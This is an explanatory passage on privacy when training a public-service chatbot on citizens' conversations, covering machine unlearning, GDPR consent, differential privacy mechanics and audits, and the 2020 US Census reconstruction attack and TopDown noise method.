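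Machine unlearning is an attempt to remove data from a model without retraining it. A typical method makes the unwanted text less probable while training on other examples to preserve the model's general ability. In 2024, Weijia Shi and colleagues tested eight methods on models with seven billion parameters. Most reduced word-for-word repetition, but only one avoided severe leakage about which records had been in the training data. Suppressing a record too strongly can also reveal it, because an unusually poor prediction of the widow's message suggests that somebody tried to remove it.

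Unlearning may also be reversible. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported in the same year that, after unlearning with methods designed to keep them useful, models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. When the researchers compressed the models by storing each number in four bits, a common way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%. Unlearning methods with mathematical guarantees exist mainly for much simpler models. An operator should therefore not promise the widow that unlearning will remove her influence on the model.

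The operator could make a narrower promise that it can keep. It could wait 30 days before using any conversation in training, which would give people time to change their minds before their data was used. It could then repeat the feedback stage for each release, using only records whose contributors still agreed. If it released a model every three months, a withdrawn record would normally be gone from the live service within about three months. Anthropic promises less. Turning its setting off prevents future training, but models that have already learned from the conversations remain in use. Retraining cannot remove a record from a model whose weights a developer has already published, and the operator would have to tell contributors this before they agreed.

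### People who never agreed

The widow's question also concerns the man she plans to marry. Suppose she mentions that he has cancer and receives a disability benefit. The GDPR probably does not apply to her, since it excludes purely personal activity, but it does apply to the operator. She can consent only to the use of data about herself. The regulation does not cover the dead, so her late husband has no rights under it, but the details of his career still reveal something about her.

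A service that relies on its users' consent needs another legal basis for the people those users mention. The Government Digital Service uses two bases for GOV.UK Chat. The second, public task, covers people whose data appear on government web pages, though the privacy notice mistakenly cites Article 6(1)(f), the legitimate-interests clause, instead of 6(1)(e). The notice names no basis for people whom users mention in their questions.

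Asking the fiancé for permission would create further privacy problems, because the pension office would have to find out who he was and would reveal to him that the widow had asked about remarriage. The GDPR does not require an organisation to identify someone merely to comply with its rules, and it relaxes the duty to inform people when doing so would take disproportionate effort. These exceptions may spare the office from having to find him, but they do not give it permission to train on information about his illness. It would be safer to remove him from the record or write a new test question about an invented couple. If the fault depends on his benefit, the office can include the benefit in the question and leave out the cancer.

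### Does technical protection make consent unnecessary?

Some methods can limit how much a trained model reveals about any one contributor. If the model would behave almost identically with or without the widow's message, she has little to lose by taking part. Asking for her consent may then do some harm, because the form adds work for her and the resulting sample may miss people whose problems most need attention. The stroke registry supports this argument, because a rule meant to respect patients left its data least complete for those who died.

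People can still object to a use that cannot expose them. The widow might agree to help improve a pension chatbot but refuse to help build a model that selects claimants for fraud checks, however well it hid her identity. The law also applies to the whole process, including training. The training program has to read her message before it can produce a model that protects her, and reading it is processing that needs a legal basis.

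The GDPR lists safeguards among the factors that decide whether a new use of data is compatible with the original one, and strong safeguards make it easier to show that training under the public task basis is proportionate. But they cannot make the widow's consent valid, because she gave it under pressure. The EDPB adds that consent does not excuse an organisation from the duties of fairness and necessity.

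Statisticians may compel answers to a census because a legislature has debated the purpose, limited the uses and set penalties for disclosure, so the census does not show that protection alone is enough. A government that wanted to train on citizens' conversations without asking them could seek a similar law. That law could name the permitted models, forbid any use against the people who wrote the messages, require a measured limit on what each model reveals, and preserve the right to object.

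## What does differential privacy guarantee?

A law that required a measured limit on what each model reveals could use differential privacy, the most widely used such measure, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. Operators usually achieve it by adding random noise to the data, the results or a model's training.

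Suppose the pension office shows its users two answers about remarriage, and 60% of those who vote prefer answer A, which names the right form. The office wants to learn this percentage without revealing how the widow voted.

### The definition

Let M be the procedure that produces the result, such as a program that counts votes or trains a model. D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one person's data, and S is any set of possible results. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S:

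Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Leaving δ aside, no result can be more than e^ε times as likely with the widow's data as without them. Because D and D′ can swap places, no result can be more than e^ε times as likely without her data as with them, either. The factor is 1.11 at ε = 0.1 and 2.72 at ε = 1. At ε = 0, every result would have to be equally likely with or without her data, and the result would be useless because it could not depend on anyone's data.

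The δ term permits rare exceptions, which can be severe. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023) describes a program that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's full record. This program satisfies the definition if δ is greater than 1/n, so operators need a δ far below that. With 10,000 contributors, even δ = 0.00001 would permit a program with a 10% chance of publishing somebody's whole conversation. The usual methods do not fail this way, but δ alone does not rule it out. The 2023 guide was a draft for NIST, the US standards institute, which issued the final version in March 2025.

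The limit set by differential privacy holds whatever an attacker already knows. Removing names does not protect a man if a reader can identify him from the fact that he worked in Norway for nine years. Differential privacy makes no distinction between identifying details and harmless ones.

However, differential privacy limits only what people learn from the widow's participation. If the office publishes that 60% of voters preferred A, a stranger may guess that she did too, but could have made the same guess if she had never voted. Near and Darais warn that the method "does not prevent somebody from making inferences about you". Differential privacy also gives little protection to groups. For example, an error of a few people per area would have left the 1942 counts of residents of Japanese ancestry almost as useful to the US Army.

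### Flipping votes before they leave the phone

The widow's phone can protect her vote before sending it by using randomised response, a survey technique from 1965. The phone reports the true vote with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and otherwise reports the opposite. At ε = 1, it keeps the vote with probability 0.731 and flips it with probability 0.269. The first probability is 2.72 times the second, which is the largest ratio the definition allows. The original technique used two coin flips and gave the true answer three times in four, equivalent to an ε of about 1.1 (Cyffers, 2025, *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*).

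Flipping pulls the result towards 50%. For every 100 voters, the office receives on average 43.86 true votes for A (60 × 0.731) and 10.76 flipped votes from people who preferred B (40 × 0.269). About 54.6% therefore appear to prefer A. The office knows the flipping probability, so it can correct the total without knowing whose votes changed:

True share = (observed share − 0.269) / (0.731 − 0.269) = (0.546 − 0.269) / 0.462 = 0.60

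Dividing by 0.462 also more than doubles any random error in the observed share. With 10,000 votes, privacy raises the standard error, a measure of the typical error, from 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points. With 200 votes, it raises the standard error from 3.5 to 7.6 points, which is too large to show reliably that A is ahead.

A reward model trained on flipped votes needs a similar correction. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% preference corresponds to a gap of 0.41 between the two scores, but training on the uncorrected votes would produce a gap of only 0.19. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) presents a training loss that removes this bias. For each vote, it multiplies the loss for the recorded choice by 0.731 and subtracts 0.269 times the loss for the opposite choice, so the effects of the flips cancel on average.

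### Adding noise to the total

If voters trust a statistical agency with their true votes, the agency can count them exactly and add noise once, to the total. It can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off equally on both sides. The scale of the noise is Δ/ε, where Δ, the sensitivity, is the most that one person can change the result. The widow can change the number of votes for A by at most 1, so at ε = 1 the scale is 1.

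Suppose 120 of 200 voters choose A and the agency publishes 121.3. If the widow had voted for B, the true total would have been 119. The agency could still have published 121.3, and that result would have been at most 2.72 times less likely. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 votes, or 0.7 percentage points. Ordinary sampling error is 3.5 points, so the noise barely changes the overall error, whereas randomised response more than doubles the overall error.

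Randomised response uses the local model of differential privacy, in which people's devices add noise before anyone collects the data. The agency's method uses the central model, in which a trusted organisation holds the true data and adds noise to what it releases. Chowdhury and colleagues proved, for a simplified reward model, that the extra error from privacy is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes in the local model, and to the number of votes itself in the central model. Likewise, in the example, going from 200 votes to 10,000 cuts the Laplace noise fiftyfold, to 0.014 points, but cuts the error from randomised response only sevenfold.

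The central model achieves its accuracy by keeping a database of true votes, which the noise does not protect. Near and Darais warn that a leak of this raw data would void the guarantee. A court order or a curious caseworker could also expose the votes, unless statistical law prevented it. In the local model, the office never receives the widow's true vote, so it cannot hand it over.

A new service with a few hundred votes would probably need the central model to learn anything useful. The local model also works poorly for complaints, because although a phone can randomly flip a vote, it could hardly randomise the widow's message enough for a small ε and keep her account of what went wrong readable.

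Even in the central model, the noise distorts results more for small groups. If only 20 of the voters had worked abroad and the agency published their total separately at ε = 1, the same 1.4 votes of noise would amount to 7 percentage points.

### Adding noise during training

A trained model consists of millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, and nobody can easily calculate how much one conversation affects the finished set. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) avoids this problem by adding noise throughout training. Ordinary training works through the data in batches. For each batch it calculates a gradient, a list that shows how to adjust every parameter to reduce the model's error. DP-SGD changes the procedure as follows:

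1. The program selects a random batch, giving every record the same small chance of inclusion.
2. It calculates a separate gradient for each record.
3. It measures the length of each gradient and shrinks any that exceed a fixed limit C. This step is called clipping.
4. It adds the clipped gradients together, then adds random noise from a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution to every number in the sum.
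5. It divides the result by the batch size, adjusts the model and starts again, while an accounting program tracks the total privacy loss.

If gᵢ is the gradient of record i, B is the batch size and σ sets the amount of noise, each adjustment uses:

(1/B) × [ Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC ]

Suppose a model has only two parameters and the widow's complaint produces the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5. With a limit of 1, the program shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). In a batch of 1,000 records, her complaint can move the average by at most 0.001. If σ is 1, the noise in each number of the average also has a standard deviation of 0.001, which is enough to obscure her contribution. But if the gradients from all 1,000 complaints pointed the same way, they could move the average by up to 1, and the noise would hardly matter.

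The model can therefore learn what many complaints have in common, but very little that comes from the widow alone. This protects her, but it also prevents training from correcting a fault that only one person has reported, so staff would have to correct it another way.

In a large model, the noise affects every parameter. With a billion parameters and the same settings, the noise added at each step would have a total length of about 32, while the useful part of the gradient would have a length of at most 1. Much of the noise cancels out over many steps. Developers can also reduce it by using larger batches or training fewer parameters, but the model usually still loses some quality.

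Separate gradients also need a lot of memory. Jiang and colleagues estimate that one example's gradient takes more than 100 gigabytes in a model with over 30 billion parameters. Large training systems split each gradient across many processors and do not normally assemble one for a single example. Partly for this reason, Jiang and colleagues developed a less demanding method that protects only the vote.

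DP-SGD is normally a central method, because the training program reads the original conversations. It protects only the records it processes. Cyffers points out that if private data also appear in the public text used for earlier training, the privacy calculation should include that training too.

### One vote or one person?

In the examples so far, each person contributed one record. The unit of privacy determines how much of a person's data may differ between D and D′: one vote, one conversation or everything the person contributed.

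Suppose the widow casts 50 votes and her phone randomises each at ε = 1. The office could truthfully advertise an ε of 1 per vote. But privacy losses add up under basic composition, so the bound for all 50 votes together is ε = 50. Since e^50 is about 5 followed by 21 zeros, this is no practical limit. Her phone would report about 37 of the votes truthfully, so if all 50 comparisons reflected the same political leaning, the majority of the reported votes would reveal it more than 99.9% of the time.

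To protect all 50 votes together at ε = 1, her phone would have to randomise each at ε = 0.02, keeping the true vote only 50.5% of the time. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) shows that the error bound for this approach grows as each person contributes more votes. If 200 people each cast 50 votes, the estimate of A's share would have a standard error of about 50 percentage points, compared with 7.6 if they had each voted once.

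A trusted agency could handle this much better. One person could change the total by 50 votes, so the agency would add Laplace noise of scale 50, which has a standard deviation of 71 votes. Among 10,000 votes, that is again only 0.7 percentage points.

Near and Darais recommend protecting everything a person contributes, unless there is a good reason to protect less. Protecting each taxi trip separately, for example, may hide one journey but still reveal where a regular passenger lives. A chatbot operator that protected each conversation separately could also expose an illness that someone asked about all year.

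An operator can limit each person's contributions, for example by keeping only ten of their votes, chosen at random, but it must know which votes came from the same person. GOV.UK Chat could use its sign-in code, while compar:IA deliberately avoids linking visitors' sessions. A service that avoids collecting identifiers may therefore be unable to offer the stronger guarantee.

Protecting all of one person's data may still not protect a secret that several people mention. If the widow and her sister both ask about the planned wedding, the bound on what their two records together reveal about it rises to 2ε.

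### How budgets add up

Privacy losses also add up when an agency analyses the same data repeatedly. Ten analyses at ε = 0.1 each have a total privacy budget of 1. This holds even if the analyst uses one result to decide what to ask next.

If the agency published a new noisy total of the same 200 votes every month at ε = 1, a reader could average the 12 figures and reduce the noise from 1.4 votes to 0.4. The total privacy loss for the year would reach ε = 12. To keep the annual privacy budget at 1, the agency would have to add 12 times as much noise to each figure, or about 17 votes (8.5 percentage points). It would do better to publish once, or to reserve most of the budget for the results that matter most, as the US Census Bureau did when it divided a budget among its 2020 tables. If different people voted each month, the agency would use each person's data only once, and the privacy losses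 would not add up.

Adding up the ε of each step overstates the total privacy loss when an agency makes many small releases or trains a model over thousands of steps. Several variants of differential privacy give tighter totals. One of them, zero-concentrated differential privacy, measures the loss of each step with a number ρ, adds up the ρ values and converts the total into ε. A hundred releases at ρ = 0.001 have a total ρ of 0.1. With δ at 0.00001, that converts to an ε of about 2.2, whereas converting each release separately and adding the results would give about 22.

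The ε converted from ρ depends on the choice of δ. Near and Darais calculate that a total ρ of 0.1 is equivalent to ε = 1.45 if δ is 10⁻², and to ε = 4.39 if δ is 10⁻²⁰. Therefore, if an operator publishes ε without δ and the unit of privacy, readers cannot compare its protection with anyone else's.

Further calculations on a protected result do not weaken the privacy guarantee, a property called post-processing. The office can therefore round 121.3 to 121, correct for the flipped votes or train a reward model on them. For a model trained with DP-SGD, the bound also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet. This is especially useful for a model with published weights, like Apertus, because anyone can download and attack it.

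The property holds only as long as nobody uses the original data again. If the agency also publishes the exact total, the noisy version no longer hides anything. Similarly, if developers train a reward model privately and then use citizens' questions as prompts when they train the chatbot, the guarantee for the reward model would not cover those questions.

### Reading ε as a change in odds

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. Suppose an observer thinks the widow is equally likely to have voted for A or B, so the odds that she voted for A are 1. If her phone reports a vote for A at ε = 1, the odds rise to 2.72, which is a probability of 73%. The table shows the highest probability an observer could reach when the guarantee compares one possible vote with another.

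| ε | Largest factor by which the odds can rise | Starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |

Many guarantees instead compare taking part with staying out. For these, *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (Pathiraja and Reiter, 2026) derives a general factor of e^(2ε). The factor is larger because a published result could be e^ε times more likely if the widow voted for A than if she stayed out, and e^ε times less likely if she voted for B. For the vote total, the factor is still at most e^ε, because changing her vote from B to A changes the total by only 1.

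Pathiraja and Reiter use their formula to choose ε. An agency decides the largest factor by which it would let the odds rise, then sets ε to half the natural logarithm of that factor. A limit of a fivefold rise gives an ε of 0.80, and a limit of a doubling gives 0.35. In the example of 200 votes, an ε of 0.35 would add noise of about 2 percentage points, which is still less than the sampling error.

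In one study of Crohn's disease, about half of the 1,095 participants had the disease, compared with 0.125% of the population. Anyone who knew that a person had taken part could raise their estimate of the odds that the person was ill about 800-fold before seeing any results. The privacy budget limits only how much the published statistics can further change that estimate.

### Do large values protect anyone?

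Near and Darais consider an ε of 1 or less strong protection in most cases, but many organisations use values up to 20, usually to improve accuracy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that on CIFAR-10, a standard test of image recognition, private models reached only 60% accuracy at an ε of about 1 and needed an ε of about 8 to exceed 80%. The best models without privacy exceed 99%.

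Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025) argue in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* that such large values make the guarantee "mostly void". An operator must then test the protection by experiment, although the main attraction of a mathematical guarantee was avoiding such tests. They add that some practical systems started with an ε of 1 or less but reached two- or three-digit totals as the privacy losses added up.

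Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez defend an older standard, k-anonymity, which requires each record to share its identifying details with at least k − 1 others. A reader should then have at most a one-in-k chance of linking a record to the right person. But they concede that this protection can fail when an agency releases overlapping datasets. K-anonymity would also be hard to apply to conversations, because almost any sentence may contain an identifying detail.

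Cyffers replies that the meaning of ε depends on how many answers are possible. If people choose one of 3,790 emoji, randomised response at an ε of 1.1 reports the wrong one 99.92% of the time. To report the right one 75% of the time, as the two coin flips do for a yes-or-no question, ε would have to be about 9.3. A large ε can therefore still leave an observer uncertain. But if the options were 3,790 possible diagnoses, an observer who began with one chance in 3,790 of guessing a patient's illness would end up 75% sure at an ε of 9.3.

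Another reply is that actual leakage is often far below the bound. Researchers measure it with an audit, typically by running a membership inference attack. Differential privacy limits how well any such attack can work. At ε = 1, for example, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of the records outside the training data can catch at most about 2.7% of those inside it. An auditor can reverse this calculation to obtain a minimum value for ε:

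ε ≥ log [ (share of training records caught − δ) / share of other records wrongly flagged ]

*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) audited Pythia-1b, a small language model trained with a guarantee of ε = 5, and estimated ε at only 0.086 on average. Audits can also expose mistakes. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) explains that an operator's claimed ε is false if the minimum ε measured by an audit exceeds it.

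However, a low audit result is weak evidence of safety, because the attack may have been poor. For example, if an attack on ordinary DPO catches 64% of training records and wrongly flags 36% of others, the formula gives a minimum ε of only 0.58, even though ordinary DPO has no privacy guarantee.

Stronger tests have come much closer to the proven limit. Modi and colleagues cite audits of DP-SGD whose measured minimum was within about 30% of it. The auditors planted unusual examples, such as mislabelled images, that a model could learn only by memorising them. Some tests came close to the limit even when the attacker saw only the finished model. Most citizens' messages would be less unusual than a planted example, but a rare complaint like the widow's might resemble one.

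Modi and colleagues also built a filter that removes suspicious examples during training. It reduced measured leakage to almost zero in many tests without changing the proven ε. They acknowledge that the filtered models may be safer than the theory can show, or that existing attacks may be unable to detect what the models leak.

Models with the same ε can also differ in how much they leak. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) reviews research in which these differences were large and depended on the models' training settings.

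A state-run service that trained at ε = 8 would still get some protection from clipping and noise, and audits could show whether known attacks succeeded. But the service would be relying on those audits more than on the proof, and it should tell contributors so. No ε above zero can support a guarantee that nobody will ever be able to re-identify a person in a database, which is what a software vendor promises in an example from NIST.

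## Did the 2020 Census need added noise, and what did it cost?

The 2020 US Census is the best-documented case of a government using differential privacy on data about its whole population. The Constitution requires the count to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states. States also use the detailed results to draw electoral districts, and agencies use them to allocate money. According to *Differential Privacy for the 2020 Census*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, the Census Bureau announced the method in 2018 and began releasing trial results in 2019.

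The Bureau changed its method because its own staff had recovered individual records from the 2010 Census tables. Critics replied that this attack did little better than guessing and that the noise would damage data the country relied on. The 2010 tables already contained some noise, so the dispute was about what kind of noise to use and how much.

### Rebuilding the 2010 records

Before publishing the 2010 results, the Bureau exchanged the records of some households with those of similar households elsewhere, a method called record swapping. It then published more than 150 billion counts, many of them for single census blocks. A block is the smallest area in the census, often bounded by streets, and some blocks have only one resident. The Bureau was stricter with individual records, releasing only a 10% sample and identifying no area with fewer than 100,000 people.

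Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tested whether the tables revealed the records that the Bureau had withheld. All of them were Bureau employees or contractors when they did the research. The simplest case was a block in Yankton, South Dakota, with one resident. One table gave the resident's race as White, another showed a man aged 25 to 29, and a third showed that he was not Hispanic. Together, the tables revealed his complete record, which no single table contained.

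Reconstructing the records for larger blocks requires a computer. Each published count is a sum over unknown individual records, so the tables form a system of equations, and software can search for a list of people that matches every count. For one block in Jefferson County, Alabama, only one list of 16 people fits. It contains a single man aged 67 to 69, who is White. Anyone who knows that a 68-year-old man lived there can work out the race in his record.

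The researchers used 34 of the published tables, which gave the exact number of men and women in each age group in each block. Only race and ethnicity remained uncertain. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one list of residents' characteristics fitted the tables, and an attacker could prove this without any confidential data. Across all blocks, 91.9% of the rebuilt records matched people's original answers, before swapping, on block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity. When exact age replaced age group, 46.6% matched.

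The rebuilt records contain no names, so an attacker has to link them to a list that does. Abowd and colleagues combined files of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates that the Bureau had bought from four data companies around 2010. If a named person matched a rebuilt record on block, sex and age, they assigned that record's race and ethnicity to the person, then compared the result with the person's census answers. They repeated the test with a list as accurate as the census, to represent a better-informed attacker.

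| Attacker's list | Records on the list | Matched | Confirmed as correct | Share of matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial data | 286.7 million | 166.1 million (57.9%) | 68.5 million (23.9%) | 41.2% |
| As accurate as the census | 276.0 million | 267.8 million (97.0%) | 208.5 million (75.5%) | 77.9% |

### How much of this was guesswork?

These totals are weak evidence if guessing would have worked as often. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) raised this objection to an earlier version of the attack in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*. In that version, 46.5% of the rebuilt records matched someone on block, exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. Ruggles and Van Riper simulated 10,000 blocks with the national mix of ages and sexes, then drew random combinations of age and sex. Someone on the block matched the combination 52.6% of the time.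 Giving everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block would be right 77.8% of the time. Multiplying the two percentages gives 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's 46.5%.

Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, also predicted each person's race from the majority race on their block. He called this a "non-attack" because census tables exist to show what neighbourhoods are like.

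The Bureau's later figures support part of this criticism. With the commercial list, guessing the most common race and ethnicity on the block gave 76.3 million correct answers, more than the 68.5 million from the reconstruction. With the accurate list, the two methods gave almost the same number. The national totals are therefore poor evidence that the tables exposed anyone.

Abowd and colleagues argue that what can be inferred about a person from the census should be compared with what could be inferred if the census had left that person out. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents described themselves as White alone in 2020. A stranger can guess that a particular resident is White, and could make the same guess if that resident had never answered. Differential privacy also distinguishes such guesses from inferences that depend on the person's own answer.

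Guessing from the neighbours fails for people who differ from them, so the researchers singled out 3.4 million people who lived on blocks with only one possible reconstruction, were the only person there of their sex and age group, and did not have the block's most common race and ethnicity. With the accurate list, the attack matched 2.4 million of them and was right about 2.3 million, or 95.2% of the matches. Guessing the most common answer was right 2.5% of the time, and guessing in proportion to the block's population 20.2%. With the commercial list, the attack was right about 560,000 people, which was almost the same share of its matches as with the accurate list.

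Chance can't explain that result, although 2.3 million people are less than 1% of the population. Ruggles and Van Riper had already found that random guessing got age and sex right in only 2.6% of cases on blocks with fewer than ten people. The Bureau's attack got age, sex, race and ethnicity all right in just over 20% of cases on those blocks. They attributed the Bureau's many errors there mainly to the tables' five-year age groups, since a guess at someone's exact age within such a group is right about a fifth of the time. But an attacker whose list includes birth dates doesn't need the tables to supply an exact age.

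They also argued that an intruder could not tell which inferences were true. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, similarly objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the same tables and give people different identities. Apart from the uncertainty that swapping adds, neither objection holds for the 97 million people in blocks where only one reconstruction fits the tables. Abowd and colleagues calculated that, with age groups in place of exact ages, at most 20.1% of the reconstructed records nationwide could differ from the swapped file the Bureau used to make the tables.

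An attacker may be able to rebuild some records correctly even when the published statistics fit more than one set of records. Dick, Dwork and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-ranked reconstruction of census microdata from published statistics*, ran a randomised search many times and ranked each rebuilt record by how often it reappeared. The records that reappeared most often were the most likely to be real. The researchers tested the attack on one census tract, an area of a few thousand people, from each state. They took records from the top of the ranking until they had half as many as the tract had distinct records. More than 90% of these were correct when the attack did not have to identify the block.

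The attack beat guesses based on the national, state or county population. It did worse than guesses based on half of the tract's own records, but better when the researchers let it start from that half. It ran on an ordinary desktop computer. However, the test used artificial census records with some odd repetitions and did not link any of them to names.

In *Database reconstruction does compromise confidentiality*, Keller and Abowd (2023), both Census Bureau employees, wrote that critics who demand a complete reconstruction set an unrealistic standard, because recovering some records with confidence is enough to put people at risk. They compared the tables to software with a known security hole, which a responsible owner fixes before anyone exploits it.

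The two sides still disagree about harm. Ruggles and Van Riper point out that the census asks only a few basic questions and outsiders can often find the answers in voter or property records, so they consider it implausible that anyone would go to such trouble to get them. Abowd and colleagues reply that race was only an example, and that people might care more about an attack that revealed a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or more residents than a lease allows. But Abowd and colleagues did not reconstruct households, so their results do not show how well such an attack would work.

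### How TopDown adds noise

The Bureau's new method, the TopDown algorithm, works through the nation, states, counties, tracts, groups of blocks and finally single blocks. For the redistricting file, it works as follows:

1. It counts the people in every combination of race, ethnicity, voting age and type of housing at each level.
2. It adds random noise to these counts. The noise comes from a bell-shaped distribution restricted to whole numbers, according to slides in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023).
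3. At the national level, it looks for whole numbers, none of them negative, that are as close as possible to the noisy counts and agree with one another.
4. It repeats the adjustment at each lower level. As Abowd and Hawes (2022) explain in *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*, the result from the level above becomes an additional constraint, so the counties in a state must add up to the state.
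5. It converts the final block counts into artificial individual records, from which the Bureau's existing software produces the tables.

The Bureau kept three kinds of total exact: the population of each state, the number of homes on each block, and the number and type of shared residences on each block, such as prisons and student halls. House seats depend on the state totals, so the noise could not move a seat from one state to another. The noise could change the published population of a county, town or block, whereas the swapping used in 2010 had left each block's population as counted.

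In June 2021, a committee of Bureau executives set the privacy budget for the redistricting file at a total ε of 19.61, with 17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for data about homes. The Bureau had used 12.2 in a trial version that April and raised the figure to improve accuracy. Later tables from the same census used additional budget.

Taken alone, an ε of 17.14 offers almost no assurance, because it allows the odds about a person's answers to rise by a factor of about 28 million. Block counts could still be very noisy because the Bureau gave single blocks only about 4% of this privacy budget, compared with about 35% for states and 31% for groups of blocks. It measured the shares in ρ, the quantity used in zero-concentrated differential privacy. The total ρ for people was 2.56, so the blocks received about 0.10. With δ at 10⁻¹⁰, that converts to an ε of about 3 for the block counts on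 their own.

The adjustment in steps 3 and 4 also introduces error. Suppose an area has 50 blocks, all 60 members of a minority live on one of them, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. About half of the other 49 blocks receive a negative count for the minority, which the program must raise to zero, while others receive a positive one. The program must then reduce the positive counts until the total is again 60. If it makes the smallest changes that satisfy these rules, it moves about three people on average from the minority's block to blocks where no member lives.

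Some results were visibly wrong. Full Stack Economics' *Why the 2020 census has 9 fake people in a single house* describes a house that the Census Bureau reported as having 14 residents when it had five or fewer.

### Noise compared with the alternatives

Abowd and colleagues applied TopDown to the 2010 answers and repeated their attack. They did the same with two versions of swapping, which moved 5% or 50% of homes to another location. The table shows the results for the 3.4 million most exposed people when the attack used the accurate list of names.

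| Method | People matched | Correct race and ethnicity | Share of matches correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 tables as published | 2.42 million | 2.30 million | 95.2% |
| Swapping 5% of homes | 3.19 million | 3.11 million | 97.4% |
| Swapping 50% of homes | 2.01 million | 1.57 million | 77.9% |
| TopDown | 0.67 million | 0.15 million | 21.8% |
| Guessing in proportion to the block | 2.42 million | 0.49 million | 20.2% |

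TopDown reduced the attack's accuracy to about that of guessing. The 5% version of swapping protected against the attack less well than the original tables did, partly because it did not concentrate on small blocks. The statistics it produced were about as accurate as those published in 2010. The 50% version was far less accurate than TopDown on most measures, and the attack was still right about three-quarters of the time.

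The Bureau could also have withheld risky counts, as it did in 1980. The 1980 rules would have removed up to 87.7% of the block-level redistricting tables. States could not have drawn districts from the rest, because they assemble new districts from blocks.

These results make a good case for adding more noise than in 2010, if the Bureau had to publish the same tables for every block. The comparison does not cover coarsening, such as publishing detailed ages only for larger areas. It also tests TopDown against only one attack. Because the proven limit is too loose to rule out a much more effective attack, most of the assurance comes from that test, as it does for a language model trained at a high ε.

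### What the noise did to the results

Christopher Kenny and colleagues published the best-known criticism of TopDown's accuracy in 2021. They compared the Bureau's trial data with the published 2010 counts for voting precincts in several states, and simulated large numbers of district maps with both. TopDown systematically undercounted precincts that were mixed by race or party. Random noise alone would not favour one kind of precinct, so the bias probably came from the adjustment made after the noise is added. Kenny and colleagues also warned that districts might break the equal-population rule. Map-makers can equalise only the published counts, so districts that look equal may differ slightly in the number of people the Bureau counted.

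The same study found that the protected data still allowed accurate predictions of a person's race. Abowd and colleagues reply that most such predictions rely on general patterns, such as those in Lincoln County, and would be just as accurate if the person had not taken part.

*Census TopDown* (2022), which mainly used reconstructed data from Texas, was more reassuring. It found that map-makers could still draw districts with acceptably equal populations and that courts could still detect racially polarised voting. Size explains much of the difference between the two studies. In a block of 40 people, an error of 5 is 12.5%. If such errors are independent, they largely cancel across a district of 400 blocks, leaving an error of about 100 people in 16,000, or 0.6%. A consistent bias does not cancel, so the undercount of mixed precincts remains a concern.

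Two of the Bureau's statisticians, Tommy Wright and Kyle Irimata, estimated in 2021 how large an area had to be for reliable results. In groups of blocks with about 450 people or more, the largest racial or ethnic group's share was within five percentage points of the 2010 figure at least 95% of the time. That may be accurate enough for drawing a district, but it is of little use for studying a minority of 20 people.

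Health researchers often need to study such minorities. In 2020, Alexis Santos-Lozada and colleagues recalculated county death rates using the Bureau's early trial data. The rates changed greatly for racial and ethnic minorities, especially in small and rural counties. A death rate divides deaths by population, so an error in the population count carries over into the rate. For example, ten deaths among 500 people is a rate of 20 per 1,000, but if noise reduces the count to 400, the rate appears to be 25. The early trial used a much smaller privacy budget than the final census, so these findings probably overstate the final error.

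A later study by Kenny and colleagues (2024) is more informative about the Bureau's choice because it compared TopDown with swapping. It used two independent runs of TopDown on 2010 data and the noisy counts from before the adjustment, which the Bureau released in 2023. These counts were too inaccurate to use without special statistical methods, particularly for Hispanic and multiracial people. The adjustment removed most of the noise and produced data about as accurate as swapping did. Errors from either method were generally no greater than the census's other errors, but could be substantial in places with few people.

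Those other errors are large. For example, the Bureau estimates that the 2020 Census missed about 5% of Hispanic residents. Privacy noise still adds to such errors, and it matters most where counts are small.

In 2022, Ryan Steed and colleagues compared how much grant money is misdirected by ordinary data error and by added privacy noise. They studied Title I, a federal programme that gives school districts grants based on estimates of how many poor children live there. In their simulations, ordinary error in those estimates misdirected about $1.06 billion a year. Adding noise at an ε of 0.1, a very strict privacy setting, misdirected about $50 million more, an increase of about 5%. The researchers used a simple noise method of their own, without TopDown's adjustment, so the result does not measure what the 2020 Census noise cost schools. It does show that a user who treats the original estimates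 as exact will exaggerate the harm from the added noise.

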